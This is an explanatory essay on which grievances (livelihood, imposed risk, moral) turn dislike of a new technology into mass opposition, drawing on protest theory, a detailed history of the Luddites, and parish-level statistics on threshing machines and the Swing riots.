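# Which Grievances Mobilize Mass Opposition to a New Technology

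## Kinds of grievance and theories of protest

Opposition to new technology is organized effort by ordinary people to stop, slow or change the use of a machine, product or technique. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, crowds in Western Europe marched against nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s, and residents of many towns now fight the building of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Most new technologies never meet resistance on this scale, including some that much of the public dislikes. Researchers who study protest disagree about why. Some point to the grievance itself, meaning a wrong, loss or threat that people blame on someone. Others think grievances are common, and organization, money and political conditions determine which ones become movements.

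### Disliking, banning and acting

A person can dislike a technology without wanting it banned, and can want it banned without doing anything to get a ban. Many shoppers, for example, dislike self-checkout tills but use them every week. Some people who want a ban hold a firmer view, called consequence-insensitive opposition, that governments should forbid the practice whatever its risks and benefits. But even this view is only an answer to a question, which takes no effort to give and doesn't show that the person would act on it.

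Mobilization is the step from holding an opinion to acting on it with others, as in protests, strikes, boycotts or organized voting. In *A Social Psychology of Protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans define protest events as citizens acting together to influence politics, either to bring about change or to prevent it. Mass opposition means collective action by many people, over months or years, against a technology or its use.

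In a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema gave four reasons why people stay away from a mass demonstration: they don't sympathize with the movement, nobody has tried to recruit them, they aren't motivated to go, or something prevents them from going. Each reason reduces the number of people left who might attend. In a hypothetical town, 60 percent of people sympathize, organizers reach half of the sympathizers, a fifth of those reached want to go, and half of those who want to go are able to, so 3 percent of the town attends. If sympathy rose to 80 percent, turnout would rise to 4 percent. If sympathy stayed at 60 percent but organizers reached every sympathizer, turnout would double to 6 percent.

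Researchers seldom observe all of these filters. According to *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), an article on recruitment to a national climate demonstration, studies of protest rarely compare people who attended with people who did not, mainly because it is hard to organize a study that begins before the event and continues after it.

### Livelihood, risk and morality

A livelihood grievance is an objection that a technology will take away people's work or reduce what they earn. A supermarket cashier has one when the store replaces half of its staffed tills with machines. An imposed-risk grievance is an objection that others are exposing people to harm or cost without their consent, as when a family learns that a company plans to build a waste incinerator at the end of their road. A moral objection is a claim that a technology is wrong in itself, on religious or other grounds. Someone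 has a moral objection if they think parents should not use a genetic test to choose a baby's sex, however safe and cheap the test becomes.

Consent matters a good deal to how people see a hazard. Williams and Payne (1985), in *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting*, drew on earlier research to list what makes a risk seem worse: exposure is involuntary, a catastrophe is possible, the effects reach later generations, and nobody can control it. They added that man-made hazards trouble people because they assume scientists understand and could control them. Unlike a flood, a leaking waste dump is someone's responsibility, so it can become a grievance in the full sense.

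Movements mix these kinds of grievance. Truck drivers who fear for their jobs may campaign about the safety of driverless trucks, because other road users also worry about safety. At a single town meeting, opponents of a data center may bring up electricity bills, noise, and what AI will do to their children's prospects. Petitions, slogans and threatening letters record what people demanded, but private motives leave fewer traces, so it makes sense to classify a movement by its demands before looking for motives.

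### Four questions and how to measure the answers

Four questions make a riot of 1830 comparable with a referendum of 2004. What did participants demand? Who turned out? How long did it last? What did it change? The main historical cases are these:

- The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816.
- In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm laborers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which did work that had kept them employed in winter.
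- Anti-nuclear movements in Western Europe and the United States fought nuclear power stations, chiefly in the 1970s and 1980s.
- From the late 1990s, European consumers, farmers and environmental groups campaigned against genetically modified food.
- In the same period churches and opponents of abortion tried to stop embryonic stem cell research, which destroys human embryos, and met countermobilization, meaning organized action by people who want the technology, in this case patients and their families.
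- Opponents of AI now include neighbors of data centers, workers, artists, safety groups and churches.

Researchers measure the size of a movement by counting protests and participants. The two measures can diverge, since one huge march may draw more people than fifty small blockades. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) used both measures for Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, coding the protests that one national newspaper in each country reported from 1975 to 1989. Organizers and police rarely agree about the size of a crowd, so Koopmans and Duyvendak always took the highest figure in the report. This exaggerates turnout, but in roughly the same way in each country, so the figures can still be compared once they are divided by population.

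Newspapers miss some protests, but Eisinger (1973), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, used them to study 43 cities over six months of 1968, with about 180 daily issues for each city. He did so partly because nobody kept an official tally of protests. He also argued that protesters with little power of their own depend on third parties to put pressure on the target, and third parties hear of a protest through the press, so an unreported protest has little force. This argument fits marches better than strikes or machine-breaking, which hurt an employer whether or not newspapers report them.

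*Who is that woman in the street* (Van Aelst and Walgrave 2001) uses surveys instead of newspaper reports, because long newspaper series are rare outside Germany and hard to compare across countries. The surveys, from 1974 to 1990, recorded what share of people in Western countries had attended a lawful demonstration. Such a general question can capture protesters whom reporters did not count, but it does not show what they were demonstrating about.

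Duration and effect are harder to interpret. A movement may end early because its members lost interest, because soldiers suppressed it, or because it won. A government that cancels a power station after large protests may have done so because electricity demand fell.

### Deprivation

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr refined the old idea that people rebel when life becomes intolerable. He argued that unrest comes from relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get. Skilled workers whose wages have begun to fall may therefore riot while a village that has always been poor stays quiet. The theory implies that opposition to a new technology should be strongest among those who lose the most relative to their expectations, and that it should rise and fall with the size of the loss.

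Tests of the idea in the years around its publication gave it little support. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) cited several studies that found little or no relation between deprivation, whether measured objectively or reported by people themselves, and either outbreaks of protest or willingness to take part. Eisinger noted that two researchers working independently could connect the 1960s riots in Black neighborhoods of American cities to little besides the size of a city's Black population. But citywide statistics are a crude test of a theory about individual feelings, and national events were stirring people in every city at once during that period. Gurr's own later studies gave more weight to how dissident groups were organized.

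### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that even if everyone in a group felt the same grievance equally strongly, each person would have a reason to let others do the work. This free-rider problem arises because most of what a movement wins is a collective good. If a campaign keeps wages up, workers who stayed at home benefit too.

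Suppose that the success of a campaign is worth $1,000 to a worker, and that joining raises the chance of success by one in 10,000. The private return from joining is

$1,000 × 1/10,000 = $0.10.

If joining a protest costs a worker $50 in lost pay and adds only 10 cents to the worker's own expected benefit, the worker ends up $49.90 worse off by joining, whatever anyone else does. If 5,000 workers face the same choice and their contributions add up, then all of them joining raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worth $500 to each. Each worker would then come out $450 ahead, but each would still do better by staying at home while the others joined.

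Olson argued that even when everyone agrees on the goal, large groups act only if something rewards the people who join or punishes those who do not. He called these rewards and punishments selective incentives. A poll in which 90 percent of workers oppose a machine therefore gives no assurance that any of them will strike. Small groups have an easier time because each member's share matters more and friends notice who failed to turn up. American unions began as small groups in building, printing and shoemaking, not in the big factories, and a large union can keep some of the advantage by being a federation of small branches.

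Olson also argued that even an unselfish person would not contribute, because nobody would notice the difference. He compared such a person to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. But in the example above, a worker who cares about the other 4,999 as much as about himself should weigh the $50 cost against a gain of 10 cents for each of the 5,000, or $500 in all, so he should contribute. Olson's conclusion depends on people not counting tiny gains to many strangers in this way, and whether they do is a question about psychology.

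He also identified cases that his theory fits badly. People who keep working for causes they admit are lost contradict it outright, though he thought such groups insignificant. If followers expect a nearly infinite benefit, as believers in a utopia may, even a tiny share of it can make joining worthwhile. The same reasoning would apply to people who think a technology could end human life.

### Resources and organization

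McCarthy and Zald took up Olson's challenge with resource mobilization, the theory that organization, money and networks explain protest better than discontent does. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters, in which case discontent cannot explain why some movements appear and others do not. One of their examples is Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The elderly needed money for medical care, but they joined lobbying groups only after the bill was before Congress, and the organizers came from a group that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had created.

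McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it time or money. Conscience constituents contribute even though they will not benefit directly if the movement wins. McCarthy and Zald therefore predicted that aggrieved people who lack resources will remain without an organization until sympathetic outsiders supply one. Control over one's own time also matters. For example, students and professors can manage a three-day trip to a demonstration in Washington more easily than hourly workers can. Workers who are losing income to a machine are short of money and often cannot leave work, so on this theory they should need allies more than middle-class protesters do, such as opponents of genetically modified food.

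A campaign can be well funded without being a mass movement. McCarthy and Zald described professional organizations that rely on donations from sympathizers and ask little else of them. These would show up in a count of organizations or budgets but not in a count of street protesters.

Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, pointed out that poor groups may have plenty of two other resources, time and commitment, the latter meaning willingness to take risks or put up with inconvenience. When a deprived group beats a privileged one without much outside help, she wrote, it has made up the difference with these resources. She also stressed density, because organizers can reach thousands of students on one campus, while women, who live scattered through the whole population, take far more resources to reach. A factory or a mining village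 has the density of a campus. People who find a technology immoral are usually scattered, unless they belong to the same church.

New movements also draw on older ones. The civil rights movement in the United States trained people and built networks that later causes used. Williams and Payne found that new local groups around American waste sites in the 1980s borrowed tactics, technical information and even their definition of the dispute from national environmental organizations. Opposition to a new technology should therefore grow fastest where an existing movement can adopt it, even if people elsewhere feel more strongly.

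### Political opportunity and framing

Political opportunity refers to features of a political system that make protest more or less likely to succeed, such as divided elites or open courts. Eisinger proposed two models of how it might affect protest. In the linear model, people protest because ordinary channels are closed to them, so the least responsive governments face the most protest. In the curvilinear model, people dare not protest under severe repression and do not need to under a very responsive government. Protest peaks between these extremes, when a closed system begins to open and people see a chance of success and lose patience with the pace of change. Later scholars have mostly built on the curvilinear model. Applied to technology, this model suggests that protest should cluster where officials have not yet decided or where parties disagree, and that a settled national commitment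 should discourage it.

Researchers can test these theories against each other when an accident affects several countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak set out what each theory predicts. If the grievance drives protest, countries with similar exposure should see similar protests. If resources drive it, protest should be strongest where the movement was strongest before the accident. If opportunity drives it, protest should be strongest where the chances of changing policy are best, which may be in a country where the problem is fairly mild.

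The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford drew attention to framing, in which organizers explain what has gone wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to take part. A weaver whose piece rate has just fallen needs little help seeing what has gone wrong and who is to blame, but as Koopmans and Duyvendak observed, people far from a damaged reactor could learn of the danger only from the authorities and the news media. The same is true of acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. Imposed-risk grievances should thus depend more than livelihood grievances on scientists and journalists, and a company or ministry with credible experts of its own has a better chance of heading them off. Framing becomes a circular explanation if researchers judge which frame was persuasive only by which movement grew, so they need evidence about the frames from before the growth.

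### Accidents and moral shocks

The study of accidents brought grievances back into the theory of protest. In 1981, Edward Walsh used the term "suddenly imposed grievance" for a new and visible harm, such as an accident, that can mobilize people who were not active before. He studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which local anti-nuclear activity rose sharply. The theory implies that a sudden harm will produce a burst of protest with many newcomers, and that a slow harm of equal size will produce less. The second implication is relevant to work, since employers often introduce machines gradually and let jobs disappear as workers retire.

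James Jasper uses the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information, such as a photograph from inside a laboratory, that outrages some people so much that they want to act even if they know nobody in the movement. The shock need not harm them. If Jasper is right, moral movements can recruit strangers, and so they depend less on the workplaces and friendship networks that Olson and Freeman thought important. Organizers can also try to produce a moral shock by choosing what to publish, whereas they do not control when a reactor accident happens. Outrage can bring people to a first meeting, but keeping them involved still takes organizing.

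### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how customers and members of organizations respond when they are unhappy with what they get. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The possibility of leaving makes complaints more effective, because the supplier has something to lose, but it also reduces the number of complaints, because many unhappy people leave instead.

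Technologies differ in how much exit they allow. A shopper who dislikes genetically modified food can buy something else if the food is labeled. A household beside a reactor can leave only by selling its home, probably at a loss. Laborers displaced by a machine can exit if other work is nearby and pays about as well, so livelihood protest should be fiercer in a slump or an isolated village than in a booming city. Moral objectors can nearly always refuse a technology for themselves, but that doesn't stop other people from using it, which is what they object to. Some will conclude that they have to campaign, while others will feel that they have done their part by abstaining.

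### Does moral conviction escape the free-rider problem?

Of the three kinds of grievance, moral objections may be the best able to keep a movement alive. In Olson's arithmetic, the 10 cents is the value of changing the outcome. People who think it wrong to stand by also value doing what is right, and they get this from joining whatever the chance of success. They can't get it by free-riding, because no one else can do their duty for them. This implies that they would keep going when the odds are poor and when others drop out.

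Fireman and Gamson (1977), in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, argued more broadly that a taste for civil rights surely affects whether someone joins a civil rights movement, even though a taste for chocolate may have no bearing on whether someone takes a job in a chocolate factory. They noted that early unions, Olson's favorite example, could not easily match the selective incentives of employers, who could hire, promote and fire workers and often call on the government for help. Workers who joined anyway must have had other reasons, and Fireman and Gamson proposed solidarity and principle. Social psychologists have since combined anger at injustice, identification with a group and belief in the group's power into a single model of collective action.

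Olson accepted that moral feeling can move people, but argued that it does so only because guilt is a selective incentive, felt by those who shirk and not by those who contribute. He left it out of his explanations, partly because nobody can prove what motivated a given person, and a theory that appeals to hidden motives is hard to test. He also mentioned the Anti-Saloon League, the American lobby against alcohol, which drew most of its support from Protestant churches. Olson thought it logically correct but not very helpful to describe the League's strength as a by-product of institutions that people had joined for other reasons, because this leaves out what is distinctive about religious motives. Still, the description suggests that the churches may have sustained the League, which would be a problem for anyone who credits moral conviction with unusual staying power.

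Workplaces and unions also solve the free-rider problem. Workmates see who crosses a picket line. Railroad unions in the United States sold accident insurance to members when many insurers refused railroad workers, and for some years the conductors' union promoted little else. By the time Olson wrote, schemes that made membership compulsory or very hard to avoid covered about 95 percent of unionized American workers. He connected the growth of American unions, from 447,000 members in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, with strikes to win recognition and closed shops. Compulsion cannot fully explain union membership, since many British industries had high membership and few closed shops. Still, a livelihood grievance often arises among people who already have an organization, or at least a shared workplace.

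The harm free riders do also depends on the tactic. Fireman and Gamson point out that when 300,000 people marched on Washington against the Vietnam War, the millions of sympathizers who stayed at home did the march no harm. Strikebreakers do harm a strike, because the strikers cannot make up for them by striking harder. Livelihood movements rely on strikes and boycotts of work, so free riders hurt them more and give them more reason to threaten waverers. A moral movement that relies on marches or lawsuits can manage with a small, committed fraction of its sympathizers. Olson observed that many people will vote for a cause to which they would give neither time nor money, since voting takes almost no effort. A moral objection might therefore win a referendum without ever producing a movement.

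### Evidence for and against the moral explanation

Protesters' responses to compensation or reassurance are one way to test whether moral objections sustain movements better than livelihood grievances do. If an employer guarantees displaced workers their old income, or a regulator shows that a product is harmless, people with a livelihood or risk grievance have less reason to protest, while moral objectors have as much reason as before. The moral explanation would gain support if movements with mainly moral demands outlasted such measures, kept their members through repeated defeats, and drew in many people who stood to gain nothing. The evidence would be stronger if this happened in places without churches or similar bodies to organize protests.

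The explanation would be weaker if surveys found that a large part of the public objected to a technology on moral grounds but few of those people ever acted. It would also be weaker if moral movements lasted only where churches ran them, and livelihood movements with equally strong unions lasted just as long. Organization would then explain how long both kinds of movement last. A union can survive for a century even though its opposition to a particular machine ends within a year in a deal over wages, so the historical record has to list how long the opposition lasted separately from how long the organization did.

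Differences in repression can mislead in a similar way. If a government hangs machine-breakers but lets churchgoers petition in peace, the churchgoers' protest will last longer, and comparing the two will reveal little about the grievances. The number of people who hold each grievance also matters. Suppose 2,000 workers in a trade of 20,000 join a strike, while 50,000 of the 20 million people who object to a technique on moral grounds join a march. The march is 25 times the size of the strike, but one in ten workers acted, compared with one in 400 moral objectors.

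## The Luddites: what the archives show

Between 1811 and 1817, workers in three English textile trades broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice stocking maker said to have taken a hammer to his machine after someone criticized his work. The three trades objected to different things, and the earliest Luddites broke stocking frames, which English workers had already been using for about two hundred years. "Luddite" has nonetheless come to mean anyone who dislikes new technology, and some opponents of AI now proudly call themselves Luddites.

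### Laws and petitions before the violence

Workers in all three trades believed the law owed them protection. The framework knitters of the East Midlands, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames, relied on a royal charter of 1663, which they understood to permit only stockings knitted in one piece and to allow their company to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In 1778 they asked Parliament to regulate wages and apprenticeship. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* reports that when the bill failed, rioters broke some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence against them.

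The croppers of Yorkshire finished woolen cloth by using hand shears to cut its raised surface level. The shears weighed forty or fifty pounds (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*), and the work took great skill. A sixteenth-century law banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface for cutting. The croppers wanted Parliament to keep the law, and large manufacturers wanted it repealed. Parliament held inquiries in 1803 and 1806 and repealed the old woolen laws in 1809.

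Cotton weavers in Lancashire asked for a minimum wage, and Parliament rejected their bill in 1808. Soldiers shot two weavers dead when crowds gathered in Manchester to protest. A strike then won a 20 percent raise, but employers cut wages again when trade slackened in 1810. By then the trade war with Napoleon had closed many foreign markets to British cloth, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

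### Nottinghamshire: cut-price stockings

Most knitters rented their frames and worked at home for hosiers, merchants who paid them by the piece. Some hosiers had begun using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings called cut-ups. Some also employed "colts," workers who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship. Both practices lowered the price of a skilled knitter's work.

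In the first protests, early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled frames without lasting damage by removing the jack-wires. They left the wires in churches, to be returned when the hosiers behaved better. On 11 March hundreds of knitters gathered in Nottingham's market place to demand work and better pay, and that night a crowd broke frames in Arnold. English Local History's *Frame Breaking in Nottingham 1811* (2026) gives the number broken as 60. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* gives it as 63 and adds that Luddites destroyed another 200 across the county in the next three weeks. On 26 March the hosiers publicly recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings, and the attacks largely stopped for the summer.

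The attacks resumed in the autumn, when trade worsened and the agreement broke down. On 10 November a crowd attacked the house of a hosier at Bulwell. The defenders killed one man, but the rest forced their way in and smashed the wide frames and the furniture. They left the standard frames alone (Randall, 2006, *Engines of Mischief*). Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, counted 151 incidents in the two main waves, from March to April 1811 and from October 1811 to February 1812. All but 27 took place in Nottinghamshire. By the end of that winter the Luddites had broken about 1,000 frames, worth £6,000 to £10,000 according to The Victorian Web.

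The Luddites chose most of their targets by what the frame made and what the hosier paid. One letter-writer warned a hosier to give out no work unless it was "full fashion full price and proper size." In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* explained that Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods made on them. The Luddites also broke ordinary frames whose users accepted reduced rates, and some frames that women worked. When a group of hosiers agreed to a raise, the knitters published the hosiers' names, which implied that their property was now safe.

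The Luddites did not always spare frames that were working at the full price. In January 1812 masked men broke five such frames in George Ball's house near Nottingham. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces the reward poster, on which Ball's workmen certified that they had no complaint against him. The same collection has a letter from a magistrate, Robert Baker, who could find no motive for some of the attacks but still thought that resentment of hosiers who underpaid was "the leading feature."

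After soldiers quieted the area in the spring of 1812, a committee under the knitter Gravener Henson petitioned Parliament to regulate the trade. The committee collected more than 10,000 signatures within days, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Historians disagree about whether the petitioners and the frame-breakers were the same people. Randall thinks that the same communities supported both. Roberts notes that Nottingham had only a quarter of the county's frames but supplied 2,629 signatures, while the rest of the county, where most of the frame-breaking took place, supplied 2,078.

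### Yorkshire: shearing frames

The croppers did object to a machine, the shearing frame, because it let less skilled workers do their job and they expected it to destroy their trade. Someone signing as Ned Ludd warned a Mr. Smith, who owned shearing frames near Holmfirth, that 300 men would come to pull them down if he didn't do so by the end of the following week.

Attacks began near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed the frames in two sets of workshops. At Honley, James Brook had already dismantled his new shearing frame out of fear, but the Luddites broke it anyway and left his other shears undamaged. They were less careful at Linthwaite, where a servant testified that thirty or more men broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and that their leader threatened to blow up the premises if he found any machinery there again.

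By early April most small workshops had lost their shearing frames or taken them down, but the large mills still had theirs. On 9 April a crowd of perhaps 300 wrecked a mill at Horbury. Three nights later William Cartwright and a party of soldiers fought off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds. Two Luddites died of their wounds, and neither was a cropper or even worked in the woolen trade. Later that month gunmen murdered William Horsfall, another mill owner. From then on the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

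### Lancashire and Cheshire: power looms

Around 1811 a steam-powered loom for coarse cotton cloth became profitable, and larger manufacturers began to install it. Handloom weavers, who worked at home, tried and failed to negotiate limits on its use. On 14 April 1812 more than 3,000 people in Stockport broke into a mill in broad daylight and destroyed its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, causing a loss of over £6,000.

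These crowds were larger and more mixed than those in the other regions. Stockport spinners had joined miners and carters to seize food in Macclesfield the day before the attack on the looms. At Middleton, where a crowd attacked Daniel Burton's mill on two successive days, miners came with picks and muskets. Those killed in the fighting with troops were two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. It is therefore hard to say how many had turned out against power looms and how many against the price of bread.

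### Soldiers and courts

In February 1812 the Home Secretary told Parliament that the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, more than any earlier local disturbance had required. By early May generals commanded about 7,000 soldiers around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. With the local militia, the total may have reached 35,000.

Under a law of 1788, frame-breaking was punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 raised the penalty to death in the hosiery and lace trades. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that this would backfire, because his informers refused to give evidence that could hang a man. The Nottingham trials that March still fell under the old law because the offenses predated the new one. The University of Nottingham's account gives seven convictions and a total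 of seventy years' transportation, though Randall counts only five men.

The government set up a special court at York in January 1813, and mass hangings followed. The National Archives puts the number of executions that year at 17. In Lancashire, juries acquitted dozens of accused Luddites later in 1812, and the government pardoned people who swore loyalty. Binfield thinks this weakened the movement there.

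In November 1813 an MP pointed out that the districts had long been peaceful, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. Parliament then passed a second *Frame Breaking Act*, which replaced the death penalty with transportation. Smaller outbreaks followed in the Midlands. In June 1816 a band under James Towle raided a lace factory at Loughborough and shot at a guard, and seven men were eventually hanged for the raid. In 1817 Parliament brought back the death penalty for frame-breaking.

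The intense phase lasted about fourteen months, from March 1811 to the end of April 1812. Binfield attributes its end to soldiers and spies, cheaper food, some concessions on wages and machinery, and the government's decision to lift the trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets.

### Bargaining, custom and hunger

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot." To get better pay, workers broke whatever would hurt an employer most, such as a loom, a haystack or a load of cloth. Hobsbawm distinguished this from workers' attacks on the labor-saving machines that would replace them, which he thought were surprisingly rare. The Nottinghamshire knitters fit his account of bargaining well, but the croppers do not, because they wanted the shearing frames removed regardless of pay.

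Frame-breaking also dealt with the free-rider problem. Knitters lived in scattered villages, had no strike funds, and could not stop a hungry neighbor from accepting less than the agreed price, but nobody could undercut them on a broken frame. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk observed that knitters who owned their frames could stop work. Firms that rented out frames had much more control over their workers, and he thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms. The Luddites also used Olson's selective incentives. Towle confessed that they destroyed reluctant knitters' potato and onion beds at night to press them to join.

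E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), put more weight on broken rights. He argued that Luddism arose as Parliament was abolishing protective laws and imposing free markets against "the will and conscience" of working people. He later called the beliefs behind such protests the moral economy. People shared a sense of fair prices, fair pay and the duties of the powerful, which they believed entitled them to act when someone violated it. Examples include the knitters' use of their charter and a Luddite poster that accused the hosier Charles Lacy of making £15,000 from fraudulent lace while reducing 700 workers to poverty.

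The Luddites' grievance was about their livelihood, not the morality of the machine itself. Knitters had used wide frames for years to make other goods without dispute. Most of the attacks stopped when hosiers restored the old prices in March 1811, and resumed when the agreement failed. People who thought the frames immoral would have had no reason to stop. Workers relied on custom to judge how much they were entitled to and whom to blame for losing it. Custom probably also helps explain why whole communities protected the Luddites despite large rewards for information, although informers had reason to fear for their lives.

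Other historians have stressed hunger and war. Malcolm Thomis saw machine-breaking as a frustrated response to the damage the Napoleonic Wars did to trade. Roberts points out that none of the knitters' complaints was new in 1811, so something else must explain the timing. Knitters in the coarser branches earned about seven shillings a week when a large loaf cost more than one shilling. Enclosure of common land had also made it harder for villagers to gather firewood or graze a cow, and poor relief was meager.

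Hunger explains the timing of the attacks better than their targets, since a starving crowd had no reason to spare the standard frames at Bulwell. It also predicts the size of the movement poorly. In Arnold, the share of people on poor relief rose from 12 percent in 1813 to 36 percent in 1816–17, but frame-breaking in those later years stayed far below the level of 1811–12. But by then the authorities had shown that they would send an army and hang people, which may have deterred many knitters.

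### Letters, spies and confessions

Much of the evidence about motives comes from threatening letters. Binfield found that writers in the Midlands appealed to custom and law, while those in Yorkshire relied more on threats. Lancashire's letters mixed the language of petitions, economics and radical politics. He attributed this mix to a new industrial population without long traditions, but Randall objects that the cotton weavers were among the best-organized workers in the country.

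Historians can seldom tell from a letter who wrote it or whether the writer ever broke a machine. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire manufacturer received a threat signed "E. Lud" that demanded higher wages and cheaper grain. A 15-year-old employee had written it, and the judge blamed the newspapers for giving him the idea. Roberts adds that many Luddites were poor and probably wrote nothing, so historians who rely on letters hear mainly from the better-paid and more literate knitters. He found 17 cases of arson and only 14 threatening letters in Nottinghamshire between October 1811 and February 1812.

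Spies had an incentive to report plots. One magistrate's agents told him that 823 weavers had sworn the Luddite oath and that about 250 already had weapons. The MP Samuel Whitbread said ten of the disguised men at a meeting near Manchester were spies who had incited the others. Two London magistrates whom the government sent to Nottingham looked for outside organizers and found none. The reliability of the spies' reports matters to the dispute over whether the Luddites wanted a revolution. Thompson thought the movement was always close to one, while Thomis saw little connection with politics. John Dinwiddy, who reexamined the evidence, concluded that industrial and political conspiracy mixed in the north in the later stages, but found no sign of this in the Midlands.

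Court records cover only the people whom the authorities caught, who often talked to save their lives. John Blackburn, arrested for attacking a gamekeeper's house, named nine leaders of the Loughborough raid. Such confessions show ties that the letters leave out, including those between brothers, neighbors and fellow poachers who went on raids together. But clerks often recorded a man's occupation only as "labourer", and frightened juries acquitted some of the accused, so nobody can calculate what share of each trade took part.

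### Defeat and local concessions

The Luddites lost on their largest demands. Parliament restored none of the old laws and rejected the new one the knitters wanted. Large mills in Yorkshire kept their shearing frames under armed guard, and Lancashire's weavers won no general limit on power looms. Hobsbawm agreed that machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole.

He did think it worked at least as well as any other method such workers had before national unions, if success means holding wages steady or delaying a machine. Cloth finishers rioted in Wiltshire in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition, the Wiltshire town of Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war. The farm laborers of the Swing riots seem to have delayed the machines they opposed for even longer. The Luddites also had local successes. Burton's firm at Middleton gave up its power looms,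 and small Yorkshire workshops did not put their shearing frames back during 1812. Hosiers in Derby made concessions quickly, which largely confined frame-breaking in Derbyshire to villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

These results are hard to separate from the effects of the slump, since an employer with unsold cloth loses little by leaving a machine idle. The clearest success is the return to the old prices in March 1811. Hosiers met to recommend it only two weeks after the first night of frame-breaking. Trade was still getting worse, so they had no commercial reason to pay more. The agreement held until the autumn.

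## Parish statistics on threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Luddites' letters and confessions help explain why particular people broke machines, but they don't show whether places with more machines had more unrest. Researchers can make that comparison for the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, which spread across much of rural England. They can match the incidents in each parish, a small unit of local government, with evidence of whether its farmers used threshing machines.

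### Winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Before mechanization, laborers did it in barns by beating the crop with flails, and the work supplied up to half of their winter income. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), the first threshing machine dates from 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few until after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Farmers could run the machines with horses, women and boys, so the men who lost threshing work got no new skilled jobs.

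The online appendix to *Rage against the machines* uses the answers that 574 parishes gave to a government inquiry in the early 1830s. Unemployment among farm laborers was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and each known machine in a parish added about two points to the gap.

The riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in late November and had largely ended by the following February. Rioters broke threshing machines, burned barns and haystacks, extorted money, assaulted poor-relief officials and sent threatening letters, many signed by an imaginary avenger called Captain Swing. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) describes the rioters' demands as largely economic: higher wages, more work, and an end to mixing wages with poor relief. Most rioters were landless laborers whom farmers hired by the day or week. Village craftsmen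 and traders made up about 16 percent of those arrested, judging by the limited records of occupation.

### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth combined a list of more than 3,000 incidents from 1830 to 1832 with their own count of threshing machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. A typical one offered a farm for sale or lease and listed a threshing machine among its assets. One manufacturer printed the names and locations of past customers. Caprettini and Voth also counted the machines listed in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official farm surveys. In total, they found about 600 machines across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

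At least one riot occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes without a known machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one. Caprettini and Voth found that each additional machine was associated with 0.39 more riots in a regression that adjusted for population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, distance from the Kent village where they place the first riot, and other factors.

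Only about a quarter of that 0.39 consists of attacks on threshing machines, and the rest is arson, threatening letters and other unrest. This fits a grievance about income better than a dislike of the machine itself, but an incident count can't show what rioters were thinking. A man who burned a haystack in a parish with a threshing machine may have been angry about the machine, his wages or the overseer who refused him relief. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) reports that in 1834 a royal commission on poor relief attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops, though these were official judgments rather than the rioters' own accounts.

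The count also gives one person's letter the same weight as a crowd of 200 breaking a machine, so it is a poor measure of how many people took part.

### Heavy soil as a natural experiment

The difference between 13.6 and 26.1 percent doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Large commercial farms may have been more likely both to buy machines and to employ many badly paid men, who might have rioted anyway. The comparison could also understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided them where they feared trouble, because the most riot-prone parishes would then have had few machines.

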